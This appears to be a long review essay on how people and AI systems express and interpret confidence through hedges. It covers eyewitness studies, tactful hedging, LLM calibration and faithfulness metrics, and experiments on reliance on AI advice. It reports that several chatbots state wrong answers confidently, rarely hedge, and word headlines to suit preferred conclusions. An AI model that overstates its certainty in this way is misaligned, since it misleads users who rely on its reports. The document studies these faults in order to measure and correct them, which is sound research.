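*Improving the Interpretation of Verbal Eyewitness Confidence Statements* (Grabman, Cash and colleagues, 2022) concludes that people confuse how accurate they think a witness is with how confident the witness meant to sound. The same confusion explains why a witness who mentions a suspect's eyes seems less sure. A short warning about the difference between confidence and accuracy removed that effect, but did less to reduce the effect of knowledge about the suspect. In *Effects of jury warnings on perceptions of eyewitness credibility* (2025), warning mock jurors that people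 interpret confidence statements differently didn't change how they rated witnesses. The jurors also didn't distinguish low from medium confidence.

Vague words may allow more of this bias. Pennekamp (2025), in *Verbal and Numeric Eyewitness Confidence*, gave 468 mock jurors a case in which an expert described the witness as "certain", "uncertain", 88% confident or 28% confident. Jurors who read words convicted more often than jurors who read numbers. Pennekamp suggests that jurors could interpret the words to fit the identification. But "certain" may sound stronger than 88%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vagueness.

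Readers who judge a speaker's confidence partly by how plausible the claim seems can count the same evidence twice. Suppose Dana's AI assistant tells her to order 120 lunches, and a colleague then writes "pretty sure it's around 120". The assistant's estimate makes 120 seem more plausible, so Dana reads "pretty sure" as 85% when the colleague meant 65%. If she then treats the 85% as independent support for 120, she counts the assistant's estimate once directly and again through her reading of the colleague's message.

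### Hedges that don't express doubt

Hedges often reflect uncertainty. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (Paige, Soubki and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark (1993) asked people trivia questions. When people felt they didn't know an answer, they paused longer, their pitch rose and they expressed more doubt. A later multiple-choice test confirmed that their sense of what they knew was fairly accurate.

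Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams (1995) then studied how listeners judge a speaker's knowledge, which they called the "feeling of another's knowing". Listeners used the speakers' cues to judge reasonably well who knew the answer. But many of those cues were pauses and intonation, so the result can't be applied directly to text. Paige and colleagues also describe a 2018 experiment that focused more on wording. Listeners rated statements such as "I think it was a mug" as less certain than unhedged ones, and their ratings were related to how unsure the speakers had felt when identifying the picture.

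People in these experiments were answering neutral questions and had little reason to spare anyone's feelings. In ordinary conversation, people also hedge for reasons other than uncertainty. Someone who says "about 200" or "sort of purple" is approximating, and may be quite sure that the approximation is good. Speakers can use "according to Priya" to make someone else responsible for a claim. They can also hedge to invite correction or soften a criticism. The confident StreetCrowd players who typed "might" and "probably" may have had some of these reasons.

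Hedging also depends on the listener. Paige and colleagues analysed recordings of people recounting a Road Runner cartoon three times, and found a hedge in about a quarter of the lines. The speakers hedged most in the first telling. They then retold the story once to the same listener and once to a new one, and hedged least with the listener who had already heard it. The order of the two retellings varied, so practice alone can't easily explain the difference between them.

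In *Why do electronic conversations seem less polite?* (Brennan and Ohaeri, 1999), 26 groups of three recalled a film clip together, either face to face or by typing. According to Paige and colleagues' summary, the typing groups used fewer words but still hedged. One wrote "it was a wreathy thingy on his neck", followed by three question marks. Brennan and Ohaeri proposed that typed conversation seems blunt partly because politeness takes effort. As *Mind Your Ps and Qs*, a study of online communities, explains their argument, hedges and indirect requests take longer to type in a fast chat. Someone who leaves out "maybe" may therefore be in a hurry rather than sure.

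Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, studied how readers interpret a hedge they take as tact. They asked 810 French adults to imagine their doctor saying they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. The two conditions are about equally common in France. Participants rated how well each percentage from 10% to 100% matched what the doctor thought, then judged whether he had said "possibly" because he was unsure or to break the news gently.

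| What the doctor said | Readers who saw tact | Best-fitting probability if they saw tact | Best-fitting probability if they saw doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| You will possibly suffer from insomnia | 17% | 71% | 57% |
| You will possibly suffer from deafness | 60% | 74% | 55% |

Overall, people judged "possible" deafness more probable than "possible" insomnia (67% against 59%). Earlier researchers attributed such differences to worry. Bonnefon and Villejoubert argue instead that worse news gives the doctor more reason to be gentle, so more readers discount the hedge. In support of this, the difference disappeared among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions (57% and 56%).

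The researchers didn't control which interpretation people chose, and they asked about it after the ratings, so some participants may have settled on a high probability first and then picked the explanation that suited it. The researchers also excluded 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news, which made the pattern clearer. Still, the result fits *Communicating likelihood and managing face* (2005), in which the same two researchers found that "possibly" and "probably" conveyed higher probabilities in criticisms and impositions than in neutral statements.

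Speakers often use probability words to be polite. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a count of American English conversation in which 39% of probability words served to manage someone's feelings or self-image rather than to express likelihood. However, *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out that almost all the research has studied the people who receive such messages. There is therefore better evidence that readers suspect tact than that they are right to suspect it in a given case.

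### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose Dana shares the lunch order in the team chat, and Omar replies, "I think that might be the wrong file." It contains two hedges, and there are at least three plausible ways to take them:

1. Omar is in doubt. He has seen only the file name, which looks odd, and he is about 50% sure that something is wrong.
2. Omar is being tactful. He has opened the file and found last year's menu. He is 95% sure but doesn't want to embarrass Dana in front of the team.
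3. Omar is protecting himself. He is 80% sure, but if he turns out to be wrong he would like to be able to say that he only thought it might be.

Dhami and Mandel describe the third motive: vague words can help people keep their credibility after a wrong prediction. If Dana gives the three readings chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, her estimate of Omar's confidence should be 0.5 × 50 + 0.3 × 95 + 0.2 × 80, or about 70%. A rule based on the literal meanings of "think" and "might" would give a much lower estimate.

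Opening the file takes a few seconds, so she should do that whatever Omar meant by "might". His meaning matters more if she has already sent the order and would have to ring the caterer to cancel it. In that case she could ask Omar what made him think so. She would learn more from an answer like "It says 2025 at the top" than from thinking further about his wording.

### Gender, status, culture and second languages

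The linguist Robin Lakoff argued in 1973 that hedges are typical of "feminine" language, which she linked to a lack of power. Studies that tested this had conflicting results. Campbell Leaper and Rachael Robnett pooled 29 of them in 2011 and found that women used tentative language slightly more than men, with a standardised difference of 0.23. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen woman would be more tentative than a randomly chosen man about 56% of the time. The difference was larger in laboratory studies and in groups. Leaper and Robnett thought it reflected sensitivity to other people more than a lack of assertiveness.

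Status may explain part of the pattern. William O'Barr and Bowman Atkins, who studied courtroom testimony, argued in 1980 that the features Lakoff described are associated more with low social standing and inexperience in court than with gender. Junior employees of any gender have an obvious reason to write "I might be missing something" to a manager, however sure they are.

Research on culture has focused on how people interpret the words. Vogel and colleagues describe a study in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in roughly the same order but gave them considerably different numbers. According to Dhami and Mandel, people reading in a second language give more similar numbers to phrases on the same side of 50%. They are also less sensitive to whether a phrase draws attention to an event happening or not happening. For example, "there's a small chance we'll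 need 200" makes people think of needing 200, while "it's unlikely we'll need 200" makes them think of not needing it, even if both mean 15%.

These reading studies don't establish how people hedge when they write in a second language. A writer who knows only a few hedges might use "maybe" for everything from 30% to 80%, but that is a guess.

Anyone who applies a fixed rule to hedges will therefore misjudge some people, just as they would misjudge "pretty sure" from A or B. Suppose two colleagues are each right 75% of the time. The first hedges 20% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, while the second hedges 70% of both, out of politeness. The first colleague's hedged answers are right 50% of the time, and the second's 75%. If Dana applies the first colleague's rate to everyone, she will underrate the second's hedged answers and lose good advice. If she applies the second's rate to everyone,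 she will underrate the first's unhedged answers, which are right 86% of the time.

Correcting for gender wouldn't solve this. The average difference between women and men is only 0.23, and individual habits vary far more than that, so a correction would be wrong for many people in both groups. A few of the colleague's past messages, marked to show which turned out right, would be more useful.

### Language models as readers

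AI assistants now summarise meetings and chats, so they also have to interpret other people's hedges. Belem and colleagues gave ten language models the same task as their 94 human participants. In a typical question, the researchers stated that Sonia believes rain is unlikely and asked how probable she thinks it is. The task requires theory of mind, the ability to reason about someone else's beliefs separately from one's own.

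The researchers first used statements that nobody could check, such as one about whether the speaker's boss has two pets. Seven of the ten models matched a randomly chosen person's answer more often than people matched each other. The best, Google's Gemini, matched a person's answer 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people. The models did this largely by giving typical answers, which varied much less than people's. A model's reading of "likely" is therefore a fair estimate of the average reader's, but a poor guide to how widely readers differ.

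The researchers then used 60 general knowledge statements, half true and half false. The speaker's confidence should have been equally clear from the wording either way, but the six best models' estimates of it averaged 7 points lower for false statements, a much larger gap than people showed. For the word "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. In a further test with 400 school science statements, nine of the ten models again gave lower estimates for false statements, by 6 to 17 points.

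The same thing can happen in ordinary writing. The researchers asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies, each of which called its finding "probable". The headline used "conclude" for the finding that humans are the main cause of climate change, but "suggests" and "possible" for the finding that vaccines increase the risk of autism. The weaker vaccine headline misreports how sure the imaginary scientists were, though an editor might well prefer it.

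Belem and colleagues conclude that models are much more susceptible to this bias than people. That holds for their trivia questions, but Grabman and Dodson's participants shifted their readings by 16 points depending on whom the police suspected. The two experiments differ too much to show whether models are more susceptible in general. People may find it easier to set aside a fact about geography than a suspicion about a crime.

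All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. Greater knowledge alone won't necessarily help, because the bias arises when a model has its own estimate of whether the statement is true. In the test with 400 statements, the larger Llama 3 model had the widest gap. The small Gemma model had no significant gap, but it was also the worst of the ten at interpreting the phrases.

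Context can also reasonably change how a model interprets a phrase. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4 took "low risk" to mean an 85% chance that an investment would rise, but a 10% chance that a medicine would cause a headache. It was worse at predicting how ambiguous people would find such phrases, because its ratings covered about twice the range of theirs.

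Finding hedges is a separate skill from interpreting them. Paige and colleagues gave GPT-4o three examples and asked it to list the hedges in the cartoon stories. It found 85% of the hedges that human coders had marked, but about 39% of the words it listed were not ones the coders had marked. BERT, a much older and smaller model that the researchers trained on the stories, found 93%, and 12% of the words it chose were not ones the coders had marked. The coders counted words such as "like" and "just" as hedges in some uses, which a model is unlikely to guess from three examples.

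Two human coders following those rules agreed almost perfectly on which words were hedges, with a kappa of 0.985. The people who labelled the Portal 2 conversations for uncertainty had a kappa of only 0.39. Written rules evidently help people agree more on whether "kind of" is a hedge than on whether the speaker was unsure.

If an assistant has already estimated 120 lunches and Dana asks it to summarise a long chat, it may make Omar's "possibly 200" sound less certain than he meant. The summary would then seem to confirm the assistant's estimate. Dana can guard against this by asking for Omar's exact words.

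## Measurements of whether an AI's wording matches its internal confidence

Asking for exact words doesn't help when the sentence in doubt is the assistant's own. If it replies that the caterer's deadline is "certainly Thursday", Dana already has the exact words, but she can't tell whether anything in the system corresponds to "certainly". Researchers can investigate this more directly with a language model than with Omar, because they can ask a model the same question twenty times and, with some models, read the probabilities used to generate the reply.

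### Three estimates of internal confidence

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, calculating a probability for every possible token before each choice. For a multiple-choice question, researchers can look up the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescale them to add up to 100%. If A has a probability of 0.36 and the other three have 0.04 each, the model's confidence in A is 0.36/0.48, or 75%.

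Internal confidence is harder to measure in free text because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model gives "Thursday" a probability of 40%, "On Thursday" 30% and "It's Thursday" 20%. The answer Thursday has a total probability of 90%, but no single wording has more than 40%. For longer replies, researchers often average the token probabilities, but this average depends heavily on how predictable the phrasing is. Many companies also don't release their models' token probabilities.

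A second method is to ask the question repeatedly and count how many answers mean the same thing, however they are phrased. This works with any model, but it multiplies the computation needed, and small samples are imprecise. If seven answers out of ten agree, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from 40% to 90%. Agreement also doesn't show that an answer is true, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, much as Koriat's participants felt surest of the mistakes they shared.

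The simplest method is to ask the model for a number. That number is still expressed confidence, so it can be as misleading as any other wording. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found that models favoured multiples of 5. Some models expressed less than 25% confidence in the option they had picked out of four, although the most likely of four options must have at least a 25% chance.

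Researchers often compare such methods by their expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose 60 answers have 90% confidence and 70% of them are right, while 40 answers have 50% confidence and 45% of them are right. The error is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 14 percentage points.

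### Turning a hedge into a score

Comparing wording with any of these estimates requires a number for the wording too. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, built a program that provides one:

1. They had four commercial models answer 200 factual questions in many different ways, from "He was precisely 20" to "Maybe he was 20", and sampled 10,000 of the sentences.
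2. Five online workers rated each sentence from 0 to 100 for how confident it sounded.
3. The researchers discarded ratings that were far from the average for the sentence's intended level of confidence. They kept the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings as a test set.
4. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, on other rated sentences to predict the average rating.

The program's predictions were typically about 7 points from the workers' average on the test sentences, compared with 13 or 14 points when the researchers simply asked GPT-5 for a score. The program scored a full set of test answers in about a second, while GPT-5 took 11 minutes.

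The program would differ from an individual reader by more than 7 points, because the filtering removed about three quarters of the 50,000 ratings, including much of the ordinary disagreement about what a hedge means. To preserve this disagreement, Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers for a lowest and highest value for each phrase, and represented the phrase by a spread of probabilities.

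### Seven answers out of ten

Suppose researchers ask Dana's assistant about the deadline ten times, and seven of the answers are Thursday. Its internal confidence, measured by agreement, is 0.7. The reply that Dana receives says, "It is certainly Thursday", which the scoring program puts at 0.95. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, use a measure of the match between the two, which they call faithfulness:

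faithfulness = 1 − |expressed confidence − internal confidence|

The faithfulness score here is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. For a reply that makes several claims, the score uses the average gap. If "probably" scores 0.7, then "It's probably Thursday" would be perfectly faithful.

The formula compares the assistant's wording with its internal confidence and doesn't include the true deadline, so a faithful answer can still be overconfident. Suppose the assistant's record shows that when seven out of ten answers agree, it is right only half the time. "Probably Thursday" is then faithful but overconfident by 20 points. "It could well be Thursday, but check" would be less faithful but more useful to Dana, who needs wording that matches the assistant's accuracy.

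Researchers can measure both an AI's internal confidence and the confidence its wording expresses without recruiting people to read the replies, as long as they have a way to score the wording. But these measurements don't show how Dana would interpret "certainly" in her own chat, or whether it would lead her to order earlier. A score based on hedges also misses other influences on perceived confidence, such as the length of an answer.

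### Where the confident tone came from

In March 2025, the *Columbia Journalism Review* tested whether chatbots could identify news articles from short extracts. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. The paper traces this kind of confident error to three stages of training.

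A model first learns to predict huge amounts of existing text, in which expressions of confidence vary with the type of writing. Ulmer and colleagues found that "100" was especially common among percentages in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people claiming to be certain. "50" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers. Developers then train the model on example conversations. In three of the four public collections of these conversations they examined, Ulmer and colleagues found more words that strengthen a claim than words that weaken it, although many expressions were too ambiguous to classify.

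In the last stage of training, the developers reward answers that people are likely to prefer, usually using a program that predicts those preferences. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which such programs gave their highest scores to plain statements and negative scores to hedged ones. Training on such scores discourages the model from hedging even when it has reason to.

The social setting also affects a model's wording. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. In strict hierarchies the models almost always expressed uncertainty, while in a neutral setting they often expressed none. Calibration also changed drastically, with errors of up to 44 points. The correct answer to a question doesn't depend on the role, so an assistant that hedges because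 it is addressing a monarch gives poor information about its answer.

### How closely the words follow

Tao and colleagues tested whether models' wording could separate right answers from wrong ones on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. They counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence. The table gives the AUC for some of the models.

| Model | Ordinary wording | Told to hedge when unsure | Stated number |
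|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

GPT-5's ordinary wording was no better than guessing, and telling it to hedge barely helped, though the numbers it stated were fairly informative. Claude Sonnet 4's hedges became quite informative when it was told to use them, but its numbers were useless. Whether Dana should ask for a word or a percentage therefore depends on the model. In a separate test, letting GPT-5 reason at length before answering substantially improved its hedges.

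Liu and colleagues measured faithfulness in 16 models on ten sets of questions. They estimated internal confidence from agreement across 20 extra answers. Without instructions about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The score gives every level of internal confidence equal weight, so a model that always sounded completely certain would get 0.5. The models behaved roughly this way, since many rarely hedged. With the best simple instruction for each set of questions, the averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62.

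These scores assume that the model uses hedges as people do. A model might instead use them in its own consistent way, such as writing "perhaps" when its internal confidence is high, and a user could learn this, just as Dana could learn Omar's habits. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models for such consistency on 11 sets of questions. For each phrase, they averaged the internal confidence of the sentences that contained it. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences with internal confidence of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the phrase's value for that model would be 0.8.

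They then checked how well these values predicted the internal confidence of new sentences. For GPT-5, the predictions were off by 11 points on average for questions from the same set and 26 points for questions from a different set. The errors for Gemini 3.1 Pro were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its phrases all had nearly the same value (the standard deviation was only 8% of the average), and values that hardly differ are easy to predict.

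Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one set of questions to another. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average correlation between rankings was 0.86. But when the researchers left out sentences without any hedge, it fell to 0.39, and for the open model Qwen3-32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. The consistency therefore came mostly from the difference between hedging and not hedging. On this evidence, it is worth noticing whether an assistant hedges, but not whether it says "probably" or "possibly". GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro now have successors, which may use hedges more consistently.

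Terranova and colleagues extended the comparison to seven languages and 23 smaller open models, with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across ten answers, then hedges, then the confidence numbers the models stated. This order partly depended on the question format. In a smaller test without answer options, hedges had a lower calibration error than token probabilities (49 points versus 54), but both were poorly calibrated.

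In the experiment, asking a model for a hedge could also change its internal confidence. The calibration error of the token probabilities averaged 11 points when the models only picked a letter, but 28 points when they also had to express their confidence in words. Researchers therefore can't assume that internal confidence stays the same while they vary the wording.

The models were better calibrated in English than in most other languages, even after the researchers accounted for differences in accuracy, so someone who consults an assistant in Hindi or Japanese can't rely on results from English. Training models to follow instructions improved the calibration of hedges and stated numbers. It worsened the calibration of token probabilities and agreement, though both became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

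### Making the wording match

The simplest way to make a model's wording better match its confidence is to give it better instructions. In the MetaFaith method, one language model writes instructions for another. These describe the second model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and include examples of hedges. On one set of trivia questions, such instructions raised faithfulness scores from 0.57 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.60 to 0.73 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those from a basic instruction 83% of the time.

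A model could score 0.75 without monitoring its uncertainty. If it expressed 50% confidence in everything, its wording would be off by 25 points on average across the range of internal confidence, which gives a faithfulness of exactly 0.75. Some of the improvement may therefore come from hedging more on every answer rather than matching the hedging to internal confidence. Liu and Cohan's results make this more plausible, because the phrases of all four models they tested became harder to tell apart by internal confidence under an instruction of this kind.

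A model can be trained to hedge by default. Tao and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 200 questions ten times each and assigned each question one of five confidence levels based on how well the answers agreed. They then trained the model on answers worded to match those levels. On a different set of questions, the AUC for separating right answers from wrong ones by the model's ordinary wording rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On the harder SimpleQA questions, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, and the model remained extremely overconfident.

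Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, instead leave the model alone and edit its replies:

1. They estimate the model's confidence in an answer, for example from the agreement across 20 responses.
2. They correct the estimate using questions with known answers. If 70% agreement has meant 50% accuracy, the target becomes 50%.
3. They search a prepared list for phrases that readers should interpret as close to the target.
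4. Another language model rewrites the reply with those phrases.

With five open models, this reduced the calibration error of the wording by 50% on a broad set of exam questions, 59% on reading comprehension and 45% on questions that invite common misconceptions. When the researchers left out the list of phrases and gave the rewriting model only the target confidence, it chose its own hedges and the wording followed the target less closely.

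Because of the second step, the final wording is meant to match the model's accuracy rather than its raw internal confidence. Yeh and colleagues also measure "faithfulness", but they mean how little the truth would surprise a reader who took the wording at face value. Matching wording to accuracy can conflict with matching it to internal confidence. Liu and colleagues found that two methods designed to better calibrate confidence to accuracy sharply reduced faithfulness in their sense, in one case from 0.57 to 0.13.

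The corrected wording would be better for Dana, as long as the correction was learned from questions like hers. In most of the tests, a correction learned on one kind of question also helped with the others. However, three small language models judged the rewritten replies in place of human readers. The researchers checked the models against the human ratings that Tao's team had collected, but nobody tested whether people made better decisions after reading the new wording.

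### Is there anything for the words to report?

A sceptic could object that wording can be faithful only if the model has an inner state for it to match. Token probabilities measure how likely each next word is, and agreement measures how consistent a batch of outputs is. Neither is necessarily the model's assessment of its own answer. The role-playing results also fit the view that "I'm fairly sure" is just a phrase that suits the conversation.

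On one view, a model has internal confidence if something inside it both reflects how well supported an answer is and influences what the model does next. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for this in four models in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They first asked 1,000 factual questions with four options and recorded the probability each model gave its chosen answer. They then asked the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

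GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, mostly those where its confidence had been low the first time. Its earlier confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

To test whether a model's internal confidence affects how often it abstains, the researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model. They averaged its activity over 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average over 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. Adding this difference to the model's activity on new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of questions. At the strongest settings, adding the difference lowered that rate to 7%,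 and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. Adding the difference didn't give Gemma any new knowledge, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was 54%, compared with 59% when the difference was subtracted.

The effect is large, but it partly follows from the method. The researchers had defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so a change in that direction could be expected to affect abstention. They attribute about two thirds of the effect to a shift of confidence from abstaining to answering, but in this experiment confidence in abstaining is just the probability of choosing to abstain. The first stage gives better evidence that the quantity should be called confidence, because the researchers measured it before abstaining was possible.

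They also asked each model, in a separate step, to rate its confidence in its answer. The ratings correlated only moderately with the token probabilities (0.3 to 0.4) and separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, but they improved predictions of when a model would abstain. In Gemma, internal activity just before an answer accounted for 39% of the variation in the ratings and 58% of the variation in the probabilities. This suggests that the two measures each reflect part of a richer internal state. Kumaran and colleagues say the pattern is consistent with a model evaluating its own answers but doesn't prove that this happens.

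So a model does seem to have an internal confidence that its words could report, and a sceptic would have to explain why it predicts what the model does. But knowing it may not help the reader much. The same internal activity separated Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of only 0.59, so even hedges that matched it perfectly would have been a poor guide to which of Gemma's answers to these questions were right.

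### Should an assistant hedge as people do?

Ulmer and colleagues argue that AI models should, up to a point, imitate how people express uncertainty, an approach they call "anthropomimetic uncertainty". They reason that users will inevitably treat a chatbot somewhat like a human speaker, so its hedges should work as users expect. In their view, a model should also use its terms as consistently across topics and conversations as individual people do, adapt to what the user already knows, and explain why it is unsure. Of the 53 papers they reviewed on the subject, 61% had models express confidence in numbers, and only 19% studied hedges that form a natural part of the answer.

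They also defend using vague words. A reply of "73%" suggests a calculated probability, even though the model may have no sound basis for choosing 73 over 60. "Probably" better reflects how rough the estimate is.

One objection is that readers generally prefer numbers, and that a vague word leaves them more room to interpret it as they like. Putting a numerical range beside the word, the format that worked best for climate and intelligence reports, would address this but sound less natural. Another objection is that human-like hedges could make people forget they are dealing with a machine, a risk that Terranova and colleagues raise. Ulmer and colleagues say they only want to limit the harm from models' existing resemblance to humans, not to make models seem more human.

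A more basic difficulty is that people also hedge out of tact or self-protection. Dana knows Omar, so she can sometimes tell why he is hedging. An assistant that copied all of his habits would say "I think" both when it was guessing and when it was 95% sure, and she would know far less about why. The consistency that Ulmer and colleagues recommend is worth copying, but hedging out of tact would make the assistant's hedges less informative.

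## Experiments in which people judge AI advice by its wording

An AI assistant's hedges help only if readers give them the right weight, and readers already have opinions about AI. When the assistant writes "120" and Omar writes "200", Dana knows that one number came from a machine before she considers how either message is worded.

### The same choices under a different label

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether that knowledge alone changes how confident an adviser seems. They ran seven preregistered experiments. In the first, 113 people looked at pairs of grainy images and decided which one contained a faint striped patch. They then watched "another person" and a "robot" do the same task, and after each choice they rated from 0 to 100 how confident the other had seemed. A program generated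 both sets of choices from the same records of real people's accuracy and speed, so the robot and the person behaved alike.

Participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 on average and the person's at 46. They also gave higher ratings to faster choices and to correct ones. An easier image raised their ratings only when the choice was correct, which matches a known pattern in people's confidence in their own choices.

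Four of the later experiments varied the task, the description or the speed of the choices:

| Task | Label for the AI | AI's perceived confidence | Person's perceived confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the striped patch, at human speed | Robot | 54 | 46 |
| Finding the striped patch, at machine speed | Robot | 64 | 52 |
| Finding the striped patch, with no picture of the agent | Computer algorithm | 57 | 48 |
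| Comparing the populations of two countries | Computer algorithm | 63 | 59 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 70 | 70 |

Colombatto and Fleming call this difference between the two ratings an illusion of confidence in AI. It shows that the label affects the ratings, but people may have rated the robot too high, the person too low, or both.

In the emotion task, ratings of the human and the algorithm did not differ significantly overall, but people gave the higher rating to whichever they watched second. The algorithm led by 71 to 67 when it came second, and the human led by 73 to 69. Some participants said afterwards that other people's choices had surprised them, so seeing human mistakes may have improved their opinion of the algorithm.

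The researchers suspected that people attribute more confidence to an agent they expect to be good at the task. To test this, they had 57 people watch two algorithms and learn after each choice whether it was correct. One algorithm was right 54% of the time and the other 79%. The researchers then made both 65% accurate, stopped giving feedback and asked for confidence ratings. Participants rated the confidence of the algorithm that had been more accurate at 59 and that of the other at 55.

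Since the researchers controlled the histories, this is good evidence that beliefs about ability cause differences in perceived confidence. It is less clear whether such beliefs explain the whole illusion. A 25-point difference in observed accuracy moved the ratings by less than 4 points, while the AI label moved them by 9 to 12 in the image tasks. Colombatto and Fleming think a general tendency to see AI as confident probably also contributes. The illusion shrank as people watched more choices, but was still present at the end of the session.

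In the remaining experiment, 52 people made their own choice about the images, saw the choice of another person or an algorithm, and could then switch. The two advisers were equally accurate. When the adviser disagreed, participants' odds of switching were roughly four times as high with the algorithm as with the person. Nobody rated confidence in this experiment, so participants may have followed the algorithm because it seemed more confident or because they expected it to be right.

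People saw only these agents' choices and response times, with no written text. The researchers registered most of the experiments between December 2022 and April 2023, before many people had much experience with chatbots. Still, the results suggest that if an assistant and Omar each answer only "120", Dana may think the assistant is surer.

### When the label is missing

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) placed AI agents in three-person text chats without telling the human members. The teams worked on a survival-ranking exercise, an ethical dilemma or a piece of creative writing. Afterwards, 786 people judged each teammate to be human or AI, or said they weren't sure.

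Participants identified 32% of the AI teammates as AI, but they also mistook 28% of the human teammates for AI, a difference that could be due to chance. Those who knew more about AI did no better. A program could distinguish the AI agents from the humans very accurately, so the chats did contain useful clues.

In a chat like this, the label can't make an agent seem more confident, but people also can't apply what they have learned about AI advice, such as that a particular assistant rarely hedges when it is wrong.

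### Adding "I'm not sure"

Research on the wording itself started with two papers from 2024. In one of them, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people had less confidence in the system, agreed with it less often and gave more accurate answers themselves. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that may have been due to chance. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites this experiment as showing that hedging lowered reliance without improving accuracy, but Kim's paper reports that accuracy did improve with the first-person hedge.

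Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues, in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty even when they were wrong. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. People relied heavily on the models' answers whether or not they contained certainty markers, so readers treat an answer without a marker much like a confident one.

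In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. People who read the model's usual explanations overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the explanations to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates moved closer to the model's, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

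That gain depends on the model's internal confidence being informative, and models seldom match their wording to it by default.

### Trusting less and trusting better

Hedges can make people trust an AI less without helping them decide when to trust it. Suppose Dana accepts 80% of her assistant's answers when it doesn't hedge, whether they are right or wrong. If it hedges every answer, she accepts only 50% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. If it could hedge only the wrong answers, she might still accept 80% of the right ones but only 40% of the wrong ones.

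| What the assistant hedges | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56 | 24 | 62 |
| Everything | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Only wrong answers | 56 | 12 | 74 |

A good decision here means accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. When the AI hedges every answer, Dana accepts 9 fewer wrong answers but also 21 fewer right ones. A researcher who measured only trust, or only how often she accepted wrong answers, would count that as progress. Appropriate reliance requires her to accept right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and when every answer is hedged, the two rates are the same.

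The calculation treats both mistakes as equally bad. If a wrong answer could poison someone and checking took a minute, hedging every answer might well be worth the inconvenience.

### Judging moves on a hidden board

Poelitz and colleagues measured both acceptance rates in a puzzle task. A person sees a target pattern made of four pieces, and an AI has 24 pieces to choose from but can't see the target. The person describes a piece and says where it goes, and the AI places one and replies. The person can't see the AI's board, so they can only detect a mistake from the AI's reply.

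The AI's messages often didn't help the Helper tell whether a move was right, because the AI tended to repeat the Helper's description. If the Helper asks for the pink piece, "I've placed the pink piece" fits every pink piece on the table. The AI would write this about equally often after right and wrong moves, so the message shouldn't change the Helper's belief about the move.

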